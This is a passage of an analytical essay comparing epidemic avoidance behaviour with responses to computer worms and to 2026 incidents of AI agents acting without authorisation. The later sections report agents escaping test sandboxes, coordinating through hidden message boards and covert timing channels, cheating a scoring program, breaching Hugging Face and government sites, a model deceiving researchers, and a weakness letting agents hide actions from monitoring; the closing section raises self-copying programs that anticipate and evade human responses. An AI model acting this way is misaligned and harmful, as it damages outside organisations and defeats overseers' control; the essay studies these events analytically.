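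Immunity could have slowed the spread even after few infections. Suppose one man in a hundred has 50 partners in some period and the others have one each. A man's number of partners affects both his chance of catching the infection and how many others he can infect, so his contribution to its spread is roughly proportional to the square of that number. The 1 percent then account for 96 percent of the potential spread. If half of them (0.5 percent of all men) become immune, Rt falls by 48 percent. Rt falls by the same amount if none are immune but all of them cut their partners by 29 percent, so immunity and behaviour change would look alike in case counts.

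These numbers are invented, but *Accumulation of Immunity in Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks Shapes Mpox Outbreak Sizes* reaches a similar conclusion with realistic numbers of partners. In its model, cases can start to fall with less than 1 percent of sexually active men infected, even if nobody changes his behaviour. In many countries and US states, cases peaked when about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of these men had been recorded as infected. As in the San Francisco study of HIV, the people at highest risk tend to be infected first, and the slowdown that follows can look like growing caution. *Epidemic modelling requires knowledge of the social network* (2024) shows in simulations that case counts can give wrong estimates of how contagious a disease is when some people have far more contacts than others.

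Models of particular countries disagree about how much behaviour and immunity each contributed. According to *Monkeypox Virus*, a model of Italy attributes a fall in the reproduction number from 1.5 to 0.6 mainly to behaviour and less to immunity. For the United Kingdom, *The role of vaccination and public awareness in forecasts of Mpox incidence* estimated that changes in behaviour had cut the reproduction number among men who have sex with men by about 40 percent, to roughly 3, just before the World Health Organization declared an emergency on 23 July. It predicted a further fall to about 2 afterwards. Its figures leave out immunity. *Public Health Impact of the MVA-BN Vaccine During the 2022 Mpox Outbreak* reports that infections and vaccinations together had lowered the effective reproduction number by about 75 percent by early September.

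Taken together, the British estimates imply the following:

| What changed | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 5 |
| Behaviour only | about 2 |
| Immunity only | about 1.3 |
| Both | about 0.5 |

By this reckoning, neither change would have been enough alone, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the decline each one caused. (The third row is somewhat artificial, because with normal behaviour more men would have caught mpox and immunity would have built up faster.)

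Berlin's outbreak also seems to have needed both immunity and behaviour change to decline. Gubela, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior change and infection induced immunity led to the decline*, simulated the city's roughly 60,000 gay men, using a survey to set how many partners they had and which of them had changed their behaviour. Cases rose until mid-June and vaccination began in July, so vaccines had little effect on the decline in the model. Growth stopped because the men with the most partners gained immunity and contacts temporarily fell. The model fitted the case counts less well when it assumed that men changed their behaviour only after a diagnosis. This suggests that caution played a role, but the result relies on the survey to identify the cautious men.

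Estimates of the effect of vaccination vary even more widely, from 7 percent of cases prevented in the Netherlands to 79 percent in Washington, DC. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of global mpox epidemics, 1970–2025*, combined 17 estimates from seven studies, all from high-income countries. On average, vaccination alone prevented 24 percent of cases, while vaccination and behaviour change together prevented 55 percent (95 percent interval 37 to 73). Three factors explained nearly all of the variation between estimates: how much behaviour changed, how early vaccination began and how many men had a first dose. Because these are largely inputs to the models, the pattern shows that the models respond to them consistently but doesn't show that the estimates are right.

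Blood tests for antibodies could show how many of the most connected men were immune, and records of their contacts during the outbreak could show how much they had cut back. Case counts after caution fades are another clue. Berlin recorded no mpox cases between January and July 2023, which suggests that immunity was by then keeping infections low. But the city had given more than 15,000 first vaccine doses by the end of October 2022, so some of that immunity may have come from vaccination, and the lack of cases in 2023 doesn't show what made the epidemic start to decline in June 2022.

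## Computer worms: patching, disconnecting and refusing to run software

Computers are easier to study than the men at risk of mpox, whose immunity and caution could not be told apart using case counts. A researcher can test over the network every day whether a server still has the flaw that a worm uses. These tests show how fast owners react to danger, which matters because a worm can spread in hours or even minutes.

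### The responses in epidemic terms

A worm infects a machine through a flaw in its software, then uses that machine to find others with the same flaw. Owners can respond in several ways, which act on different parts of the formula Rt = R0 × S × c:

| Response | Effect on the epidemic | When the owner stops worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting, or blocking the worm's traffic | Lowers contact, c | The machine is as vulnerable as before |
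| Patching, which installs a correction for the flaw | Lowers the susceptible share, S | The machine stays protected against that flaw |
| Refusing to run a program, or switching off the faulty feature | Removes one type of contact | Protection lasts until someone runs it again |
| Cleaning or restarting an infected machine | Shortens the infectious period | The worm can return unless the owner also patches |

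Disconnecting a machine is like staying at home. Patching is closer to vaccination, so the 1/R0 limit on how many can escape infection does not apply. A patched machine is immune without having had the worm and stays immune after its owner forgets the danger, so a few days of alarm can protect it permanently. But a patch closes only one flaw, and the population is still susceptible to a worm that uses a different one.

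### Before and after the Slapper worm

On 30 July 2002 the developers of OpenSSL, which web servers use to encrypt connections, announced a flaw that let an attacker take over a server, and released a fix the same day. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, followed 891 servers from that day on and tested them regularly for the flaw. A worm called Slapper began to exploit it 45 days later, on 13 September, so Rescorla could compare how the same owners responded to the flaw before and after the worm appeared.

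| Time | Share of servers fixed |
|---|---|
| One day after the announcement | 16 percent |
| One week | 20 or 23 percent (Rescorla gives both) |
| Two weeks | less than a third |
| When Slapper appeared | just over 40 percent |
| Projected level after Slapper | 68 percent |

Patching had almost stopped three weeks after the announcement, so the second round was very probably a response to the worm. In that round, nearly half of the owners who had done nothing until then fixed their servers. Rescorla concludes that owners fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who patch when someone exploits it, and those who never patch.

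This is the closest that patching studies come to testing prevalence-elastic avoidance. In the terms of Geoffard and Philipson's model, the reservation prevalence was zero for a third of owners, slightly above zero for another third, and higher than prevalence ever got for the rest. An elasticity can't be calculated, because prevalence rose from zero, which is an infinite percentage increase. Owners also responded to news that a worm existed, and the study does not show whether they would have responded more to 100,000 infections than to 10,000.

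Some owners may have missed the first announcement. Rescorla doubts that this explains much, since news of the worm came through the same channels. He thinks it more likely that many had chosen to wait, which can be sensible because patches have faults of their own. The first OpenSSL fix had a fault that let attackers crash the server. The developers corrected it ten days after the original announcement, but most owners who had installed the first version did not install the second. Rescorla describes users as having a limited willingness to install security fixes.

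Owners could have protected most servers much more easily by changing one line in a settings file to turn off an outdated feature that almost nobody needed. Only about five of the 891 servers consistently showed signs of this change. More than 90 percent of software suppliers' warnings did not mention that only servers with this feature were vulnerable, so most owners probably did not know they had the option. Like the teenagers in Kenya, they needed to know specifically what put them at risk.

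Within four weeks, owners had fixed 70 percent of the servers that were fully up to date before the announcement, but less than 10 percent of those running some of the oldest versions. Patching therefore removes the most careful owners from the susceptible population first, whereas infection tends to remove the boldest people first. After a round of patching, the remaining vulnerable owners are harder to persuade than the average owner was at the start.

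Rescorla measured which servers were vulnerable, but not which ones Slapper infected. His study is good evidence that owners responded to a worm, but it can't show how many infections their response prevented.

### Heartbleed and the effect of an email

A second flaw in OpenSSL, Heartbleed, became public on 7 April 2014. It let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. Server owners again had to decide whether to patch, this time under far more publicity, although Heartbleed was not a worm. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that 24 to 55 percent of the sites with encrypted connections among the million most popular websites had been vulnerable. The share had fallen to 11 percent two days after the announcement and to 3.1 percent after two months.

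Only about 6 to 13 percent of the vulnerable sites remained unpatched after two months, compared with almost 60 percent of Rescorla's servers after six weeks. Popular sites have more staff than average, which explains part of the difference. All hundred of the most visited sites were safe within 48 hours. Attackers also first tried to exploit the flaw less than a day after it was announced, which gave owners less time to wait and see.

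Even so, patching became very slow after two weeks. Durumeric and colleagues then emailed the people responsible for networks that still had vulnerable machines. They split these contacts randomly into two groups and emailed one nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5 percent of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8 percent of the group that had not yet received an email.

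The emails probably worked by giving people local information, in this case a list of their own vulnerable machines, rather than by making them aware of Heartbleed. All 17 contacts who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed and taken some action. Several explained that they had missed the machines in question or did not control them directly.

The experiment left out printers, cameras and other devices with built-in software, which made up 56 percent of the vulnerable machines the researchers had found. Their owners often had no way to install a fix, and in those cases fear could have made the machines safe only by leading someone to unplug them.

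Patching also could not undo a theft that had already happened. Besides the patch, a site whose secret key might have leaked needed a new key and a new certificate, the file that proves its identity to visitors. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10 percent replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 percent of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Over the same month, 73 percent of vulnerable machines received the patch, which was the more widely discussed step.

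### Code Red: a response during the spread

Slapper and Heartbleed show how owners respond over weeks, while Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers, shows what owners can do in a day. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy recorded more than 359,000 computers infected in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. The worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, Universal Time.

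*Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) reports that more than 150,000 computers infected with the Code Red worm had stopped sending out attacks before midnight. The number still sending them fell during the last several hours before midnight, but in a model where infected machines stay infected and nobody reacts, that number can only rise or level off.

Zou and colleagues therefore added people's reactions to the standard epidemic equations. Written for shares of all vulnerable machines, with their values filled in, the model is:

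dS/dt = −β × S × I − 0.06 × S × J

dI/dt = β × S × I − 0.05 × I

β = 0.8 × (1 − I)^3

S is the share of machines still susceptible, I is the share spreading the worm, and J is the share ever infected, including recovered machines. The term 0.06 × S × J represents owners who patch in time. It grows with total infections, as people hear about the worm, and does not shrink when current infections fall. Owners in this model keep responding to past infections, as people respond to total deaths in work by Weitz and colleagues. The term 0.05 × I represents infected machines that someone cleans, patches or disconnects.

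At the start, almost every infected machine is still spreading the worm, so I and J are nearly equal. A susceptible machine is then about 13 times as likely to catch the worm as to receive a patch (0.8/0.06). R0 is 16 (0.8/0.05), high enough that without patching or congestion the worm would eventually infect practically every vulnerable machine. In the model, it had infected about 60 percent by 19:00. An earlier analysis without the extra terms had concluded that nearly all were infected by then.

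But the last equation represents network congestion rather than caution. Code Red sent out so much traffic that it overloaded some internet routers, which slowed its own spread. In the equation, when 30 percent of machines are infectious, transmission falls to 0.7^3, or 34 percent, of its initial value. So congestion could have caused much of the slowdown that one might attribute to owners' precautions.

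Zou and colleagues chose the values to match the observed curve and acknowledge that they had no way to determine them in advance. Other things could also have reduced the attacks. The decline began at about four in the afternoon in New York, when some offices were starting to switch off their computers. Restarting a machine also removed the worm, but left the machine open to reinfection. The data are convincing evidence that a large share of infected machines stopped spreading the worm within hours, but much weaker evidence of how many stopped because an owner was worried.

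Code Red was due to start spreading again on 1 August. Two days earlier, in the mailing-list discussion *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, a researcher at the internet measurement group CAIDA wrote that patching was "as slow as we feared". By 1 August, people had downloaded Microsoft's patch more than a million times, and Zou and colleagues report that the second outbreak did substantially less damage because so many machines had received the patch. Both accounts could be right if many owners patched at the last moment. Downloads are also an uncertain measure of patching, since an administrator can install one downloaded copy on a hundred machines or on none.

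The alarm seems to have improved security more widely. *Code Red* (2001), an article on a Netcraft survey, reports that the worm led many online shops to patch their Microsoft servers for the first time. The share of servers whose administration pages were open to anyone on the internet fell from 35 percent in June to 10 percent in August. Netcraft had an interest in the subject because it sold security testing, but the fall is good evidence that behaviour changed, as was the decline in other respiratory infections in Hong Kong during SARS.

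### Slammer: faster than anyone could react

Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind the Slammer worm by July 2002, six months before the worm appeared on 25 January 2003. The worm still infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). If patching followed the same course as in Rescorla's study, very few additional machines were patched in the last five of those six months.

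Slammer tried internet addresses at random, and there are about 4.3 billion of them. The number of machines that one infected machine infects per second is therefore

scans per second × vulnerable machines / 4.3 billion

Early in the Slammer outbreak, each infected machine made about 4,000 scans a second, and at least 75,000 machines were vulnerable. Each infected machine would therefore infect 0.07 others a second, so the number infected should double about every ten seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, put the doubling time at 8.5 seconds. At that rate, the worm would spread from one machine to 75,000 in a little over two minutes, though congestion slowed the final stage.

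The doubling time also determines how quickly owners would have to act. To keep Rt at 1 while nearly every target is still susceptible, they must stop the average infected machine before it infects more than one other. That takes the doubling time divided by 0.69:

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | over 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
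| Average time allowed to stop an infected machine | 53 minutes | 12 seconds |

An exceptionally alert group of administrators might have met the first deadline, but nobody could have met the second. Many networks started blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick given that people had to notice and diagnose the problem on a Saturday. Moore and colleagues found that the blocking relieved congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. They concluded that only automatic defences can act in time against such a worm.

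Blocking Slammer's traffic was also unusually easy because the worm used a network port that hardly anything important depended on. If it had used the port that carries ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. How much people lose by avoiding contact depends on which contact they have to give up, as it did for families caring for relatives with Ebola.

Patching in advance would have protected the patched machines but, unlike vaccination against most human diseases, would have given the others almost no protection. If an infected machine keeps scanning for an hour before someone stops it, Slammer's R0 is about 290 and the herd immunity threshold is 99.7 percent. If owners had patched two thirds of the 75,000 machines, the doubling time would have tripled to about 26 seconds, and the worm could still have infected the remaining 25,000 within roughly six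 minutes.

### When disconnecting cuts off the remedy

Disconnecting works immediately and needs no patch, but a disconnected machine can't download one, and its owner may be unable to find out what to do. This happened in November 1988 with the Morris worm, which infected perhaps 10 percent of the computers then on the internet, according to an informal estimate in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*. Many universities and laboratories cut their connections. That kept the worm out but also delayed the messages in which programmers were sharing fixes. An early anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm reached most sites too late to be useful.

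The WannaCry worm, which locked people's files and demanded payment, struck in 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a fix. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England, and that more than half of those had no infection. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, so they could not email the national bodies coordinating the response. A quick end to an outbreak may be weak evidence of avoidance. WannaCry largely stopped spreading because a security researcher registered a web address that turned out to work as an off switch.

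Owners who reconnect without a patch only delay infection, like people who stop avoiding others while a virus is still circulating. At its peak, Slammer made 55 million scans a second. If these had been spread evenly over all addresses, each address would have been scanned about every 78 seconds. The owner of a reconnected, vulnerable machine would have had only about that long, on average, to find the patch.

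Disconnecting makes more sense when the remedy is available and the owner knows how to get it. The day after the Heartbleed announcement, the Bitcoin exchanges Bitstamp and Bitfinex suspended transactions until they had patched their servers, giving up a short period of business to avoid operating while vulnerable.

### Conficker: infection without a warning

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the Conficker worm exploited in October 2008. The worm appeared a month later and infected millions of computers. In 2009 a group of companies and researchers took control of the internet addresses meant to send it instructions, so infected machines did little visible harm after that. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology still counted about a million infected machines. They found that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

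The containment probably contributed to this persistence. An owner whose computer works normally sees no sign of risk, and newspapers lose interest in a worm that does nothing. As with HIV treatment, making the infection less harmful weakened the reason to act, so a machine can stay infected until its owner throws it away.

Rescorla's projection that a third of servers would remain vulnerable points to the same difficulty. The owners of those servers had not responded to the flaw or to a worm that exploited it. Even if everyone else patches, the infection can survive on their servers.

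### Why owners leave machines unpatched

Patching takes staff time, can stop a business for an hour and may break other software. It also protects other people, who do not pay for it. Terrence August and Tunay Tunca modelled these incentives in 2006. In a simplified version of their argument, the risk to an unpatched machine is proportional to u, the share of machines that nobody has patched. An owner patches if

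cost of patching < p × u × L

where p is the chance of infection if nobody patches and L is the loss from infection. Patching stops once the two sides are equal, at

u = cost of patching / (p × L)

If patching costs $100, an infection costs $1,000 and p is 50 percent, 20 percent of machines stay unpatched. If patching cost $50, only 10 percent would. The formula has the same form as the reservation prevalence, with the share of unpatched machines in place of the share of infected people.

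August and Tunca found that, for commercial software, paying people to patch works better than forcing them when both the security risk and the cost of patching are high. Rescorla mentions a related proposal that companies likely to be attacked by infected machines should pay the owners of those machines to upgrade.

Free-riding is a weaker explanation for why the victims of a worm like Slammer hadn't patched. Slammer infected nearly every vulnerable machine, so p × u was close to 1 for an unpatched machine however many others had patched. Other people's patches could have protected its owner only by leaving so few targets that nobody bothered to write the worm. The effort of patching, ignorance and doubt that an attack would come seem more likely reasons.

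The person responsible for patching often looks after many machines, which reduces the work per machine. In Rescorla's study, 71 percent of servers on the smallest networks were still vulnerable after 27 days, compared with 15 percent at Verio, the largest hosting company. But one company's decision can also leave many machines exposed. Another host, Alabanza, fixed none of its servers in the first round and all of them once Slapper appeared. With Heartbleed, the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers fell from 4.6 to 2.6 percent in a single day because a few companies patched, an abrupt change of a kind rarely seen in the behaviour of a human population.

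Automatic updates install the patch whether or not the owner has heard of the danger. Protection then no longer depends on perceived risk, so its prevalence elasticity is zero. This helps against a fast worm because the patch can be in place before the first infection. Automatic updates could also protect many of the one-third of owners who never respond.

Automatic updates carry risks too. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A hospital that tests every update for a week before installing it protects itself from such accidents but remains vulnerable to a worm during that week.

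Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch was released to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. The median time before mass exploitation was visible on the internet was five days. These figures cover attacks of all kinds, most of which do not involve worms, but they suggest that patching still typically takes much longer than attackers need.

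### When the update carries the worm

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public collection of ready-made JavaScript components, known as packages. When developers installed an infected package, the worm stole their passwords and access keys and used any that allowed publishing to release infected versions of other packages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency counted more than 500 infected packages. A second wave in November infected hundreds more, and further self-spreading attacks on npm followed in 2026.

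Updating quickly was the best protection against Slammer, but these worms spread when developers installed new versions of software, so those whose systems automatically fetched the latest version were more exposed. Refusing to run software therefore became the main form of avoidance. The agency advised developers to stay with versions published before the attack, and some installation tools added a setting to ignore any version less than a few days old.

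Waiting can work well if someone finds infected versions quickly. Suppose the registry removes an infected version within a day on average, and 90 percent of developers wait three days before installing anything new. Nearly all the developers who wait avoid the worm. It can still reach the other 10 percent, but each infected version is installed about a tenth as often, so R0 falls by about 90 percent. This depends on security companies examining new versions without running them on their customers' machines. If detection relied on the first victims noticing the worm, and everyone waited three days, it would also be discovered three days later.

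The same delay holds back genuine security fixes. A developer who always waits three days would have been exposed to Heartbleed for two days after the first attacks began. Developers can make an exception for urgent fixes, but then they have to decide which announcements to trust, which is harder when a worm publishes under a respected developer's name.

Even after the infected version is removed from a machine, the keys it stole keep working until their owner cancels them, as leaked certificate keys did after Heartbleed. A developer who deletes the component but keeps the old keys may seem to have fixed the problem, but can still be the source of the next infection.

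## AI agents in 2026: what operators did after unauthorised actions

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An AI agent is a language model that runs commands and uses software to carry out a task with little supervision. These incidents show how long operators take to notice that their software is doing harm, how much of it they switch off, and when they switch it back on. They have no reproduction number because they were not epidemics of self-copying AI.

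### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case began in the sandboxes where OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills. These sandboxes are meant to keep the models off the internet. Agents inside them could fetch software through an internal store called Artifactory. In August OpenAI published a technical report that gives the date of each step in the case.

On 13 May agents began using the store to exchange notes, asking one another for files they could not reach. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden access at about that time. On 26 June agents made themselves administrators of the store, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on 4 July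 the agents' heavy use brought the store down. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July.

By 8 July agents had got back onto the internet through a different flaw, and they were writing their notes in folder names instead of files. OpenAI had trained these agents during the weeks when the first message board existed, which may be why they built another. Their persistence was fairly new. In a July post about a different test, OpenAI wrote that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while its new model often kept looking for a way out.

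Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. This was partly because the warnings did not reach the managers responsible for responding to incidents. In early July those managers did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen agents using it in May. Epidemic models usually assume that a risk signal reaches either everybody or the neighbours of a case, but at OpenAI it reached only a few employees.

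### Who noticed the intrusion

The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tests. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Two employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had been doing. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary by one of the three, Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours,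 the agents had a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

Methods and passwords spread from agent to agent. When one agent worked out how to make a Hugging Face server reveal its files, agents in other tests repeated the method. This spread was the closest the incident came to contagion, and cutting off the message board would have slowed it. But OpenAI had started the agents itself, so it could stop them.

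Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had gone to the police, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems, which was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

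OpenAI raised the alarm that led to the discovery 11 days after the agents regained internet access, and it connected the intrusion with its own tests a week after the intrusion ended. Without Hugging Face's announcement and the unrelated alarm, OpenAI might have taken much longer. By the time it made the connection, the owner of the machines under attack had responded, as a server's owner might respond to a worm. OpenAI acted at the source, which was more like isolating a patient.

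### A pause in stages

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the intrusion, the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet in its research clusters. It let each type of work resume once staff judged it safe. By 23 July, it had reported that all work with the model family behind most of the intrusion was shut down. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

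For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this covered only some of its training, and that the agents had also hacked four other services. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, smaller training runs were under way, but its largest planned run remained on hold.

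It is unclear how much of this pause was a reaction to the intrusion. OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be capable of extremely damaging cyberattacks. The intrusion and this evidence came within weeks of each other, so their effects are as hard to separate as those of fear and lockdowns in March 2020.

OpenAI wrote that its caution came at great cost and delayed its research. It estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity that had triggered it.

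### A quick alarm and a slow stop in September

A real escape tested the new system on 20 September. A research model stuck on a search task found a configuration error in the service that looks up internet addresses, and used it to query a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that the automatic shutdown failed.

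Detection time had fallen from days in July to minutes in September. But if the 30-minute rule applied to this alarm, OpenAI overran it by two hours. Nothing was copying itself in this case, but a worm that doubled every 37 minutes, as Code Red did, would have grown about 22-fold in the 165 minutes between the possible start of the escape and the end of the run.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Russian-language outlet The Insider connects the pause with reports that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) connects it with the escape of 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* supports TechSpot's account,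 because it reports that training resumed on 1 October, which means the pause began on the day of the escape.

The public learned only on 23 October that the pause had ended. During the pause, OpenAI had set teams of agents to break out of the research environment. They escaped from virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to confine them, and some passed messages to one another by timing how fast the processor's memory responded. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had cut many connections after July but kept those it used for measuring performance, logging and checking identities, and the agents found flaws in almost all of these services. These connections remained because they were hard to do without, like contacts within a household during a lockdown.

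The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. For months, therefore, anyone relying on official releases could not install the correction.

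Since the pause ended, models in training have continued to use a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, about eight weeks after the escape, still describes this as the responsible approach. Infobae reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had made a similar change two weeks earlier. Like the lasting changes in contact that let more people escape infection in the epidemic models, the restriction does not lapse when a few quiet weeks make people less worried. However, OpenAI has said it will lift the restriction once safety research has advanced far enough.

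### A model held back

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done.

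Holding back a model before release is a stronger measure than refusing to install a suspicious program, because one decision keeps the model from every customer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after scrapping an earlier version. If customers would otherwise have had the earlier version in October, they waited only two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. That may have been enough time to correct the fault, but the release also came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hurry.

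### Incidents that surfaced weeks later

In other cases the companies took longer to find out what their agents had done. On 18 June an agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company responsible found out in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent gained access.

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public admission, and has since resumed them. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations going back to April. OpenAI's incident may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. If so, the news served as a risk signal between firms, like the closures across the rest of Europe that Sweden's residents could see in March 2020.

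| Incident | Unauthorised action | Company found out | Company told the public or government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's evaluations | from April | by 30 July | 30 July |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Query to a public chatbot | 20 September | within 15 minutes | by 26 September |

The table probably makes operators look quicker than they are, because it can include only incidents that somebody has found. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, reviewing its models' past activity after July, has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Many of those actions must have gone unnoticed, or at least unreported, when they happened. In a pilot review published on 22 October, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.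 OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

An operator who waits for an incident before acting will act only if the incident is visible. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

### Did users become more careful?

People kept using AI after the Hugging Face intrusion. In September, two months later, OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure alone does not establish that demand hardly responds to danger.

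But even very cautious users would have gained almost nothing by giving up ChatGPT that month. The July intrusion harmed Hugging Face and a few other services. OpenAI reports that the intrusion did not affect customers' data, and that the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. Geoffard and Philipson's model predicts continued growth in use among people who do not bear the risk.

The number of weekly users is also a poor measure of contact. Someone who used to let an agent read their email and now only asks it for recipes still counts as one weekly user. The American phone data on shop visits had the same weakness. A better measure would be the number of agents that can run commands and how many systems each can reach.

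According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by the big developers' agents, including invented results, escapes from sandboxes and actions that users had not wanted. Some of this behaviour puts users themselves at risk, and a company whose agent deletes its files has a reason to restrict agents. A fairer test of how strongly users respond to such risks would count the organisations that banned or disconnected agents after these reports, and check how many were using them again six months later.

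### Closer to a mandate than to avoidance

In these incidents a handful of managers decided for thousands of agents at once, whereas in an epidemic millions of people decide separately how much contact to give up. When OpenAI's leaders closed a test to everyone, including researchers who might have preferred to continue, their order worked like a mandate for people inside the company.

Central control lets a company stop all of its own agents, even if it overlooks a version for a few days. In Rescorla's study, by comparison, about a third of the servers were likely to stay vulnerable because their owners never reacted. But under central control, one misjudgement can affect all the agents. On 27 June, all the agents in an ExploitGym run were allowed to continue on the advice of a few people on call. If many separate operators had been making that decision, some would probably have been more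 cautious.

A company's pause also differs from a mandate because a government that orders a lockdown is supposed to weigh the harm to everyone, while a company pays for its own pause and bears only part of the damage its agents do to others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause costs $50 million and removes a 20 percent chance of an incident that would cause $1 billion of harm. The pause prevents $200 million of expected harm, so it is well worth it for society as a whole. But if only a fifth of that harm would fall on the company, the pause saves the company $40 million, which is less than it costs, so the company keeps its agents running. Syverson made the same argument about people's precautions during the pandemic.

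Legal liability, reputation and the threat of regulation make a company bear more of the harm its agents cause, while competition gives it more to lose by stopping them. OpenAI paused twice, so the harm it expected to bear was evidently enough to make it stop on those occasions, but this does not show whether the pauses were long enough.

A permanent rule, like automatic updates, would apply whether or not there had been a recent scare, so it would depend less on how alarmed managers were. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and again before release. But OpenAI wrote these rules and can change them, and they cover only the agents that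 it runs or releases.

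## Could a program that anticipates the response defeat it?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could switch them off once it understood what they were doing. A program that copied itself onto machines with many different owners would be harder to stop. Epidemics give some reason for hope, because people take more precautions as a disease spreads. Similarly, as the program reached more machines, more people would notice the damage and disconnect their machines, patch them or refuse to run the program, even if nobody organised them.

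*Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics* (Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh, 2015) points out that malware differs from a biological epidemic because the attacker can foresee the defender's response and adapt to it. An anticipating replicator is a self-copying program that makes such predictions itself and chooses its actions accordingly. Avoidance requires people to see a risk signal early, be able to change their behaviour, and keep up the change for as long as the danger lasts. The program could interfere with these conditions.

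### Hiding the harm

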